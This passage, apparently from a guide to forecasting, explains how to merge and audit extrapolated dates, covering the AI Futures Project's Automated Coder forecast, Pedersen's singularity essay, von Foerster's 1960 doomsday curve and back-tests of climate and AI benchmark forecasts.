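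In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast that merges three indicators to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizons, which it considered usable but flawed because no one knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

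The group added two indicators, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Revenue is the annualised figure for the leading AI developer. The group relates it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and so far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in that index.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, puts present uplift at 2, the threshold at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time.

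| Change | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Threshold of 32, the full model's median | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound | 44 |

The group prefers uplift mainly because its threshold is less uncertain. The table supports this, since raising the threshold by more than half delays the predicted date by less than four months. The weakness of this measure is that the present level of uplift is uncertain. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR's controlled study, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, was probably biased downwards because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

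Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model combines the methods' probability distributions into a weighted mixture. Uplift gets the most weight. Time horizon is easier to measure, and it is a more direct sign of coding ability than revenue. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) set revenue aside, partly because it was unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI. The threshold is still unclear, so the forecasters now guess it.

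The three methods gave similar dates, so their weights make little difference to the result. Kokotajlo was struck that they "gave basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident. Mixing the three distributions would not add this confidence, because a mixture of similar distributions is about as wide as each of them. The extra confidence is a separate judgement that depends on how independent the methods are.

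The three methods overlap considerably. The same people chose the parameters, and Kokotajlo's doubling time for uplift partly defers to Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters. The uplift and revenue estimates both rely on data from Anthropic, and all three methods use the same model of effective compute. The group acknowledges in a footnote that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results before setting his own parameters.

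The August update describes an error in the model, which had assumed that today's rate of progress is what humans would achieve without AI's help. As AI began to contribute, this assumption made the predicted date too early. The group found the error by examining the model's logic. Agreement between dates could not have exposed it, because three anchors attached to the same model could have agreed closely on a wrong date.

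Earlier updates have moved such dates by years. When the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's previous model, the predicted date for full automation of coding moved about three to five years later. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New data caused part of that shift, but Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one. This change removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time of four months, and he based it on his impression of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

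The forecasters adjust the merged distribution by hand. Lifland shifts it later to allow for unknown flaws in the model. He did the same with the previous model, which predicted December 2028 for a somewhat stronger milestone. His own prediction was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. Its probabilities were 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he reduced to 60% and 80%.

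### Stating the result

Halstead presents his answer in a good form, a list of probabilities by date that stops short of 100%. The remaining 20% covers both a later arrival and no arrival. Separating the two where possible is helpful because they call for different plans.

Before merging the dates, the forecaster has to estimate the probability of "never" for each indicator. This probability includes the share of bootstrap rounds in which the curve fails to reach the threshold, which comes from the fit. It also includes two parts that the fit does not provide: the weight the forecaster gives to curves with a low ceiling, and the chance that the indicator crosses its threshold without the event happening.

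Suppose the three indicators in the example have probabilities of 5%, 10% and 40% of never crossing, and that their dates are otherwise as before. The rules treat these probabilities very differently:

- An equal mixture averages them, which gives 18%.
- Averaging quantiles gives 40%, the largest of the three, because an average that includes one infinite date is infinite.
- If all three must cross, and they are independent, the event never happens with a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 49%.
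- If one is enough, the probability falls to 0.2%.

For the mixture, the forecaster would publish something like this:

| By the start of | Probability that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 41% |
| 2035 | 65% |
| 2040 | 72% |
| 2050 | 81% |
| Never | 18% |

The table should appear with the definition of the event, the date of the forecast, the separate date from each indicator, the merging rule with its weights, and any conditions on the forecast. The AI Futures Project discovered that its members had been making different assumptions about government intervention, and it now states that its forecasts assume development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. Readers who expect a slowdown need to know that the dates don't account for one.

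If readers insist on one date, the median is the best choice, provided it counts the "never" cases. The average is undefined when some outcomes have no date, and dropping those outcomes makes the event look nearer and more certain. In the mixture, including them moves the median only from 2030.7 to 2031.3, but the 80% interval no longer has an upper limit. If all three indicators must cross, including them moves the median from 2040 to late 2051, and if the probability of "never" were slightly higher, there would be no median.

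## Auditing a published date built on five indicators

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) dates the technological singularity to Tuesday, 18 July 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. The essay is partly a joke, and Cam Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged" and states most of its limits himself. But it follows the same steps as a serious forecast and explains them openly enough for a reader to check. It also drew a large audience, with 1,370 points and 748 comments four days after it was posted on the technology forum Hacker News.

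### The procedure

Pedersen uses five indicators:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects
- tokens per dollar, which is how much text a language model processes for a given price
- intervals between releases of frontier models
- AI papers about "emergent" behaviour on arXiv, a site where researchers post their papers, counted over the previous 12 months
- the share of code written by Copilot, an AI coding assistant

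He then takes these steps:

1. Take the logarithm of tokens per dollar, invert the release intervals so that shorter ones score higher, and rescale every series to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each candidate pole t_s, fit the hyperbola k/(t_s − t) + c to each series, with a separate k and c for each.
3. See how R² changes as the candidate pole moves later. A series whose R² peaks at a finite pole gets a vote on the date. A series whose R² keeps rising gets none.
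4. Put a 95% interval on the date by profile likelihood, moving the pole in both directions until the fit becomes significantly worse.
5. Leave out each series in turn and see how far the date moves.

Only the paper count had a peak, so it alone set the date.

Rescaling a series to the range from 0 to 1 leaves R² unchanged at every candidate pole, because it only multiplies the series by a constant and adds another, and k and c absorb both. Taking logarithms, however, changes the shape of a series, which can determine whether that series contributes to the predicted date.

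### The event came last

A forecaster should define the event before fitting anything. Pedersen obtains the date first and then gives it several meanings. The essay describes it as the point when research on emergence "goes vertical", when the current trend must break because something new happens or growth levels off, and when people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines. A count of papers is direct evidence only for the first meaning. The essay supports the third with figures on layoffs, delayed laws and falling trust in AI, but the fit uses none of them.

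Pedersen says the whole result depends on whether excitement among researchers leads or lags behind technical progress. The essay does not settle this. If papers follow new capabilities, the paper count could keep accelerating for a while after technical progress had slowed.

Pedersen also chose the curve based on the desired answer, picking a hyperbola over an exponential because a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. His other reason is that better AI helps to build better AI. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this feedback produces a pole only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. Papers about emergence respond to earlier papers and to new models, and the time needed to run experiments and write up the results probably sets a minimum length for each round.

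### Which series could have voted

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human attention accelerates towards a pole. Much of this contrast comes from how he prepared the data, which gave the five series unequal chances of influencing the predicted date.

| Indicator | Preparation or limit | When R² can peak at a future pole |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU scores | Maximum of 100% | Only while scores are still speeding up |
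| Tokens per dollar | Logarithm | Only if growth is faster than exponential |
| Release intervals | Inverted | Depends on how he inverted them |
| "Emergent" papers | Raw count | Whenever the count bends upwards |
| Copilot's share of code | Two data points | Never |

MMLU scores were close to their ceiling by 2025. Pedersen's corrected figures are 88.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.8% for o1 and 90.8% for GPT-4.5. As he notes, a hyperbola is the wrong shape for such a series. The scores would look the same whether AI systems had stopped improving or had become far better at things that MMLU doesn't test.

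Pedersen had a good reason to take logarithms of tokens per dollar. The raw values span five orders of magnitude, and one cheap model, Gemini Flash, would otherwise dominate the fit. But a straight line through logarithms means that the raw quantity grows by a constant percentage, so this series doesn't show improvement at a constant rate. If the growth is exponential, taking logarithms removed the same kind of curvature that qualified the paper count to contribute to the predicted date.

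The essay says only that the release intervals are "inverted", which could describe at least two calculations that make shorter intervals score higher. The choice between them can matter a lot. Suppose the interval fell in a straight line from 12 months at the start of 2022 to 4 months at the start of 2026. Subtracting each interval from 12 gives a rising straight line, which has no peak and no vote. Dividing 1 by each interval gives the number of releases per month, which is an exact hyperbola with a pole at the start of 2028.

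Copilot has only two data points, so for any candidate pole, k and c can be chosen to make the hyperbola pass through both. R² is therefore always 1 and has no peak. Pedersen also says this.

### What the peak shows

As the section on R² showed, exponential growth also produces a peak, although it has no pole. Pedersen compares hyperbolas with other hyperbolas and with straight lines, but not with an exponential.

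Modest growth would be enough to produce his date. These five invented counts cover the 12 months up to the start of each year from 2022 to 2026: 1,000, 1,214, 1,474, 1,789 and 2,172. They grow by 21.4% a year, so they double every 3.6 years and never reach infinity. A straight line fits them with an R² of 0.987, while the R² of a hyperbola peaks at 0.99999 when its pole is in July 2034. If the number of AI papers grew at this rate and a constant share of them mentioned emergence, Pedersen's rule would give a singularity in that month. The next table shows how small changes move the pole.

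| Change to the invented counts | Best-fitting pole |
|---|---|
| None | July 2034 |
| Latest count 1% higher | July 2033 |
| Latest count 1% lower | October 2035 |
| Window moved forward a year, same growth rate | July 2035 |
| Logarithms instead of raw counts | none |

One per cent of the latest count, 2,172 papers, is 22. If papers appear independently of each other, chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of √2,172, or 47 papers. Adding 47 papers to the count moves the pole to 2032, and removing 47 moves it to 2037. The milliseconds on the countdown come from the computer's arithmetic and do not measure how well the data determine the date.

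The predicted date also depends on how the count is defined. A total over the previous 12 months roughly reflects the publication rate six months earlier. If Pedersen dated each total to the end of its period, a hyperbola for the publication rate would have its pole around January 2034 instead of July. Six months is trivial on a scale of decades, but large for a forecast that is specific to the day.

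To test for a pole, a forecaster could fit the exponential ae^(bt) + c to the same counts. The exponential and the hyperbola with its pole each have three parameters, so their sums of squared errors can be compared without a penalty for complexity. If the exponential fits about as well, the peak in R² is not evidence of a pole.

Another weakness of the voting rule is that it sets no minimum height for a peak. Random errors make a truly straight series bend slightly upwards about as often as downwards, so it gets a vote about half the time if the search extends far enough into the future. With four straight series and independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a vote is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. Pedersen describes the peak in the paper count as clear, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Anyone who reuses the rule should still simulate straight series with realistic errors and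 require a peak higher than those simulations usually produce.

### The interval

Pedersen's profile-likelihood interval gives a range of dates for the pole, assuming there is one. Applied to the invented counts above, with the small-sample cut-off, the method gives a 95% interval from September 2033 to August 2035. This interval is only two years wide, and it excludes the correct answer, which is that there is no pole. It is narrow because the exponential is so close to a hyperbola over five points that the hyperbola fits with only small errors, which the method treats as noise.

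A late upper limit would be a useful warning, but an early one shows only that a hyperbola fits much better than a straight line. It doesn't rule out an exponential, because the family k/(t_s − t) + c contains no exponentials. Fitting the more general power law from the section on poles would allow the interval to extend to "never".

The interval also doesn't account for the fact that Pedersen tried five series and kept the paper count, the only one that gave a date. If his counts are less than a year apart, neighbouring 12-month totals include many of the same papers. Their errors are therefore correlated, which usually makes this kind of interval too narrow.

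### The sensitivity table and the correction

The leave-one-out table is the most useful part of the essay. Dropping the paper count moves the date to the end of the search range, while dropping any other series leaves it unchanged. Pedersen correctly concludes that the paper count alone determines the date.

He also concludes that a series never had a signal if removing it changes nothing. This doesn't follow, because the voting rule had already excluded those series, so removing them couldn't change anything, whatever they contained.

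The day after the essay appeared on Hacker News, Pedersen published a correction that demonstrates this. A reader, Connor Shepherd, had found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, by 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points. Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. The unchanged date only confirms that MMLU had no influence on it, whereas in many forecasts it would be a sign of robustness. Any other series that lacked a peak would have produced the same date.

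A more informative table would give the date recomputed without each paper count in turn, as the earlier section on data windows did for METR's time horizons. It would also give the date with the counts on a log scale, with tokens per dollar on its original scale, and with the release intervals inverted both ways.

### Is selecting more honest than averaging?

Pedersen defends his rule as "more honest" than averaging five series into a date that none of them supports. He is right about that kind of average, because when he fitted all the series with one shared pole, the best date was always the end of the search range.

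Averaging separate dates would be no better, because the result would depend on where the forecaster chose to stop searching. If the search ends in 2100, MMLU, tokens per dollar and release intervals each return 2100, the paper count returns mid-2034, and the average of the four is 2083. If the search ends in 2200, the average is 2158.

However, his argument does not justify discarding the series without a peak. "No finite pole" is a result, and a forecaster can include it when merging the indicators. If the four series with more than two points were weighted equally, "no pole" would get three-quarters of the probability, and the merged forecast would have no median date. A rule that counts only the series with a date will produce a date whenever at least one series bends upwards, however many others do not. Nordhaus's two positive tests, in the previous section, had the same problem.

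The 75% would not be a sound estimate either, since MMLU and tokens per dollar had little chance of contributing a vote. The five series support the more limited claim that papers about emergence were increasing at an accelerating pace up to early 2026. Pedersen comes close to saying this when he describes the date as really about research on emergence. He also suggests adding harder benchmarks, purchases of computing power and salaries. More series would help only if he prepared them all in the same way and compared the hyperbola with an exponential. Otherwise, each new series that grows exponentially on its original scale would add another vote for a pole that may not exist.

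## Testing the procedure on dates that have passed

A back-test runs a forecasting procedure on data up to an earlier cut-off and compares the result with what followed. Nobody can check Pedersen's date of 18 July 2034 yet, but anyone with his counts of papers could rerun the procedure on the data up to 2023 and then up to 2024. If the predicted date moved a year later with each added year of data, as it does when a hyperbola is fitted to exponential growth in a moving window, the procedure would fail the back-test.

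### How to run a back-test

1. Write down the whole procedure, including the rules for choosing indicators, curve and data window.
2. Choose several cut-off dates before looking at any results.
3. At each cut-off, refit everything using only what was known then.
4. Record the predicted date, its interval, and the values the curve predicts for later measurements.
5. Compare these with the later data. Note the size and sign of each error, how often the later values fall inside the intervals, and how far the date moves between cut-offs.
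6. Do the same for a simple rival, such as constant growth at the latest rate.

Using only what was known at the cut-off is hard, because agencies revise old figures and the forecaster already knows roughly what happened. For example, *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 with the curve C/(t_s − t)² and finds a pole on Saturday, 23 July 2005. For 2000, that curve gives over $500 trillion in 1990 dollars, while the actual figure was roughly $37 trillion. But nobody made this forecast in 1973. The fit uses output estimates from 2001, and its window stops just as the post-war boom ended.

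### A short back-test on time horizons

The six time horizons from the section on fitting one trend are enough for a small example. For each row of the table, the line is fitted to the models released up to a cut-off and used to predict the horizons of later models, in hours, with 95% prediction intervals.

| Last model in the fit | Trend reaches 167 hours | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
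|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 10 April 2028 | 2.5 (0.7–9.1) | 4.0 (1.0–16) | 5.5 (1.3–23) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7 February 2028 | – | 4.6 (1.7–12) | 6.3 (2.2–18) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14 January 2028 | – | – | 6.7 (3.1–14) |
| *Measured by METR* | – | 3.6 | 5.3 | about 12 |

All the measured values fall inside the intervals, but this is weak support for the procedure because the intervals are very wide and the six comparisons involve only three models. The signs of the errors are more informative, since every forecast was too low and the crossing date moved earlier at each cut-off. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 to the fit moves the date again, to 4 November 2027.

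The last comparison is not quite fair because METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 includes its March 2026 correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, and the six fitted values do not. Without the correction, the figure could have been as high as 15 hours, just outside the interval of 3.1 to 14.4. But METR's lowest alternative estimate for this model is 5 hours 9 minutes, which would make the forecast of 6.7 hours too high. With an outcome this uncertain, a single comparison can't show whether the forecast was too high or too low.

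The table also uses values that METR published in January 2026, measured on a set of tasks that was not yet available in May 2025. METR's original paper, which came out at about that time, gave a doubling time of 207 days. Extrapolating from o3's 121 minutes at that rate gives 5.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is again too low.

### The population forecast of 1960

The best-documented date to have passed comes from a study of world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began by disputing the usual assumption that crowding slows growth. That may hold for fruit flies in a milk bottle, they argued, but people communicate and form coalitions. A larger population can therefore protect itself better against nature, and its growth rate rises with its size:

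dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is the power law from the section on poles, N = K/(t_s − t)^k, with k as the exponent.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after removing those that seemed to be copied from one another. Least squares gave a pole at 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, an exponent of 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹. The data typically deviated from the curve by about 7%.

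The title names Friday, 13 November 2026. The .87 in the predicted date falls in mid-November, but two decimals narrow a date only to a span of about four days, and the stated error is five and a half years. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and Yakovenko calls the choice of day a joke.

Even the ±5.50 is hard to interpret, because the paper does not state whether it is one standard error or something wider. If it is one standard error, the 95% interval runs from 2015 to 2038. The ±5.50 also assumes that the 24 estimates have independent errors, although all figures for early centuries are reconstructions. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the curve, finds that a pole around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also looks reasonable. That fit was judged only by eye, but the six population figures in the section on poles also left the pole very uncertain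 when the exponent was free to vary.

According to the paper's own back-test, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are roughly a quarter, a quarter and an eighth of the time then left. But the test measures distance from the 1960 estimate, since there was no actual event to compare with. It shows that the estimates were converging as data accumulated, but they could have been converging on the wrong date.

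Von Foerster and colleagues were confident that their date was correct to within about ten years, partly because it lay only 4% beyond the last observation. That percentage depends on counting years from the birth of Christ. Measured in population, the extrapolation was infinitely long, because their formula predicts an infinite population on that date.

They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then estimated that the universe was 24 billion years old. They excused this by saying that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. The curve's failure so far outside the data was still a reason to doubt its extrapolation into the future.

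It is unclear how seriously von Foerster and his coauthors meant the predicted date. According to TIME (1960), von Foerster did not really believe that people would multiply to infinity, and used the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. The paper's subtitle makes the date conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and in the last pages they call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate.

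### The letters and the later checks

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in letters to *Science*. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), a reprint of an article by the historian Alan MacEachern, quotes the words "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The authors replied with a spirited defence of their mathematics. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern reports from von Foerster's papers that one reply began as a withering rebuttal of a letter written in jest. Von Foerster learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite the reply.

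*"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies* (1962) was the authors' last reply. A projection is what follows from stated assumptions, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper was both, because its subtitle states an assumption but its text claims to predict the date of doomsday to within about ten years.

Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two articles in *Science* that checked the curve against new data, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). Readers can repeat the checks with the table, which compares the dates when world population reached each successive billion with the dates predicted by the 1960 curve and by a simple alternative, exponential growth at 1.2% a year, the average rate between 1927 and 1960.

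| Year | Population (billions) | 1960 curve | Exponential | Pole from the last two billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2039 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 2059 |
| 2011 | 7 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 2083 |
| 2022 | 8 | 41.6 | 6.4 | 2099 |

The last column is a crude back-test that applies the inverse plot from the section on poles to the two latest milestones. The milestones are one billion apart, so the pole is at the later date plus the gap in years times the earlier population in billions. For 1960, this gives 1960 + 33 × 2 = 2026, the same year von Foerster and colleagues got from 24 estimates.

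In 1974 and 1987, population was above the curve, by about 12% and 6%, so Umpleby's title was accurate. In the table, the curve is also at least as close to the actual population as the exponential in 1974, 1987 and 1999. In Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall says that professional demographers repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the hyperbola was consistently more accurate than their projections.

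### When the curve failed

The growth rate gave the first sign that the 1960 curve was failing. On that curve, population grows at a rate of 0.99/(t_s − t), which is 1.6% a year in 1963 and 2.3% in 1984. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), actual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963. It then declined, while the rate on the curve kept rising.

Between 1974 and 1987, population grew by an average of 1.7% a year, while the growth rate of the curve rose from 1.9% to 2.5%. Population stayed "ahead of schedule" only because of the lead it had built up in the 1960s. Checking growth rates in 1987 would have shown that the prediction was going to fail, even though the population level still seemed to support it.

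Population stayed ahead of the curve until about halfway to doomsday. SciTechDaily dates the change to around 1993, while *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) shows population still ahead in 1994. The difference is unimportant, since the curve gives about 5.6 billion at that point and the real figure was almost the same. The curve then rose quickly above the real population, because a hyperbola grows most just before its pole.

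Willms concluded that the data up to 2010 no longer supported the model. He proposed curves with five free parameters that level off at a ceiling. Such a curve will almost automatically fit better than the old one, so its ceiling needs its own back-test before anyone relies on it.

Yakovenko kept the hyperbola for 1700 to 2000, with its pole at 2030, and changed what happens near the pole:

N = C/√((t_s − t)² + τ²)

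Far from t_s, this formula reduces to the old hyperbola. Near t_s, the constant τ keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks instead of going to infinity. With C at 263 billion person-years and τ at 32 years, it peaks at 8.2 billion in 2030.

Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts world population at around 8.3 billion, already slightly above the peak in that forecast. The margin is too small to show that the forecast is wrong, especially since Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run a little below those of the United Nations. The years after 2030 will be a much stronger test. The formula is symmetric about the peak, so it gives about 6 billion people in 2060, as in 2000, and 3.4 billion in 2100. The United Nations expects around 10 billion in 2100, according to Nautilus. The symmetry comes entirely from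 the choice of formula, because data from before a peak can't show that the decline will mirror the rise.

### What people said when the day came

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The paper came out during the record growth of the early 1960s, and nobody could know then that growth was at its peak.

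In *Science*, Birchenall attributes the failed prediction to a kind of sampling error, in which von Foerster treated the demographic conditions of his own time as permanent. Birchenall adds that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends since the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Peter McDonald, a demographer cited by IBTimes UK, thinks fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead. If he is right, no method could have predicted a pole 66 years away, and the stated error of 5.5 years was far too small.

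The one remaining defence of the paper is that its condition did not hold. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, almost exactly the cut the paper called for. This doesn't show that the paper caused the fall. But a conditional date is useful only to someone who knows how likely the condition is, which the paper did not estimate.

Birchenall ends with a mock date of his own. He applies Japan's annual population loss of 0.77% to the whole world and finds that the planet would be empty on Tuesday, 5 May 3108. At a constant loss of 0.77% a year, however, about two million people would still be alive in 3108, and the last one would survive until around 4980, so he must have used some other curve or threshold.

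### Two dates from climate science

In 2023, Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, would collapse. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. They measured these fluctuations in sea-surface temperatures since 1870 and extrapolated to the point where recovery stops. Their estimate was around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095.

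It is too early to check that date against the outcome, but in 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested the procedure by changing its inputs. They applied it to other temperature-based indicators and data sets and got dates from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping time from historical data. Their range shows that the 70-year interval depended on one choice of indicator and data, not that a collapse is far off. The choice of window had a similar effect on the table of METR's dates, where it mattered most.

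Some predicted dates for an ice-free Arctic summer have passed and can now be checked. In 2012, Wieslaw Maslowski and colleagues extended a steep decline in ice volume in a straight line and predicted a nearly ice-free September in 2016, plus or minus three years. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. In September 2019, at the end of the predicted range, about 4 million remained. The trend was fitted to data ending in 2007, a record low at the time, and a decline fitted to data that end on an extreme low tends to be too steep.

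Climate models, the alternative to extrapolation, had not done well either. In 2007, Julienne Stroeve and colleagues showed that Arctic sea ice was retreating faster than the models had projected. As with population, a simple curve predicted better than the experts' models for some years before it failed, so a back-test that ended during those years would have favoured the curve.

### Back-tests of AI forecasts

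In 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores, using 38 language models. Some methods predicted a model's score directly from its release date or training compute, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a score. To forecast the scores of AI agents, they chose a method that uses release date to predict Elo rating (here based on people's comparisons of chatbot answers), then uses that rating to predict the score.

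It predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. The best score developers had reported by then was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5. An error of six percentage points is respectable for a one-year forecast, but it can look deceptively small when scores are near 100%. The agents failed on about 19% of the problems, nearly one and a half times the predicted 13%.

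In a 2024 study, David Owen of Epoch AI tested extrapolation over computing power instead of time. Predictions for models trained with ten times as much compute missed the average score on a broad collection of tasks by 6 percentage points, and scores on individual tasks by 18. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so forecasters should expect errors closer to 18 points when an event depends on one specific skill.

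Dividing an error in a score by the rate of progress gives the error in the date. OpenAI's agents gained 23 points in seven months on two-to-four-hour research tasks, or 3.3 points a month. At that rate, an error of 6 points shifts the date by about two months, and an error of 18 points shifts it by about five and a half months.

Curves with a pole, a date at which the predicted value becomes infinite, have done worse. Valentin2026 fitted five poles to METR's horizons in 2025 but later withdrew the argument. Three of those dates have now passed, the latest on 15 November 2026, and the longest horizons reported this autumn were about a work-week. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to similar data, and its predictions were too low.

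None of this tests a forecast several years ahead. METR's series starts in 2019, and if the first fit uses a year or so of data, the rest has room for only two three-year forecasts that do not overlap. Adding more cut-off dates adds hardly any evidence, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their data and cover most of the same period.

### What a few famous failures can show

Expired dates for an event that has not happened yet cannot show that this kind of forecast always comes too early, because every such date is necessarily too early. Suppose 100 forecasters predict an event that will happen in 2040, and their dates are spread evenly from 2020 to 2060, so that on average they are exactly right. At the start of 2026, 15 of the dates have passed and proved too early, but none of the dates after 2040 can have been proved too late.

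Fame worsens the selection bias. The 1960 paper is well known because it named a Friday the 13th, while many duller extrapolations from the same years have been forgotten, whether or not they came true. We therefore can't use the failures people remember to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

One miss does not show that a forecaster's intervals are too narrow, since a sound 80% interval misses one time in five. Even if the intervals are sound, ten independent forecasts will produce six or fewer hits about 12% of the time. Five or fewer hits would happen only 3% of the time, so that result starts to be evidence against the intervals.

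However, a single case can refute the general claim that a close fit over a long period makes a pole trustworthy. In this case, the curve matched two thousand years of data to within 7% but failed within 35 years. The case also shows that an interval calculated from the scatter around a curve can leave out the main risk, which here was a change in how many children people had.

To find out how often dated forecasts fail, a researcher would have to choose a source in advance, such as one journal over ten years, collect every dated extrapolation in it, and score the successes along with the failures. Forecasts of threshold events that have already happened are the most useful, because they could have been too early or too late.

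Forecasters can also make their dates easier to test by publishing the values that the curve predicts for earlier years. Von Foerster and colleagues printed their formula in full, so anyone could calculate that it gave 6.8 billion people for 1999. The actual population that year was 6 billion, so the error was visible 27 years before the predicted doomsday.
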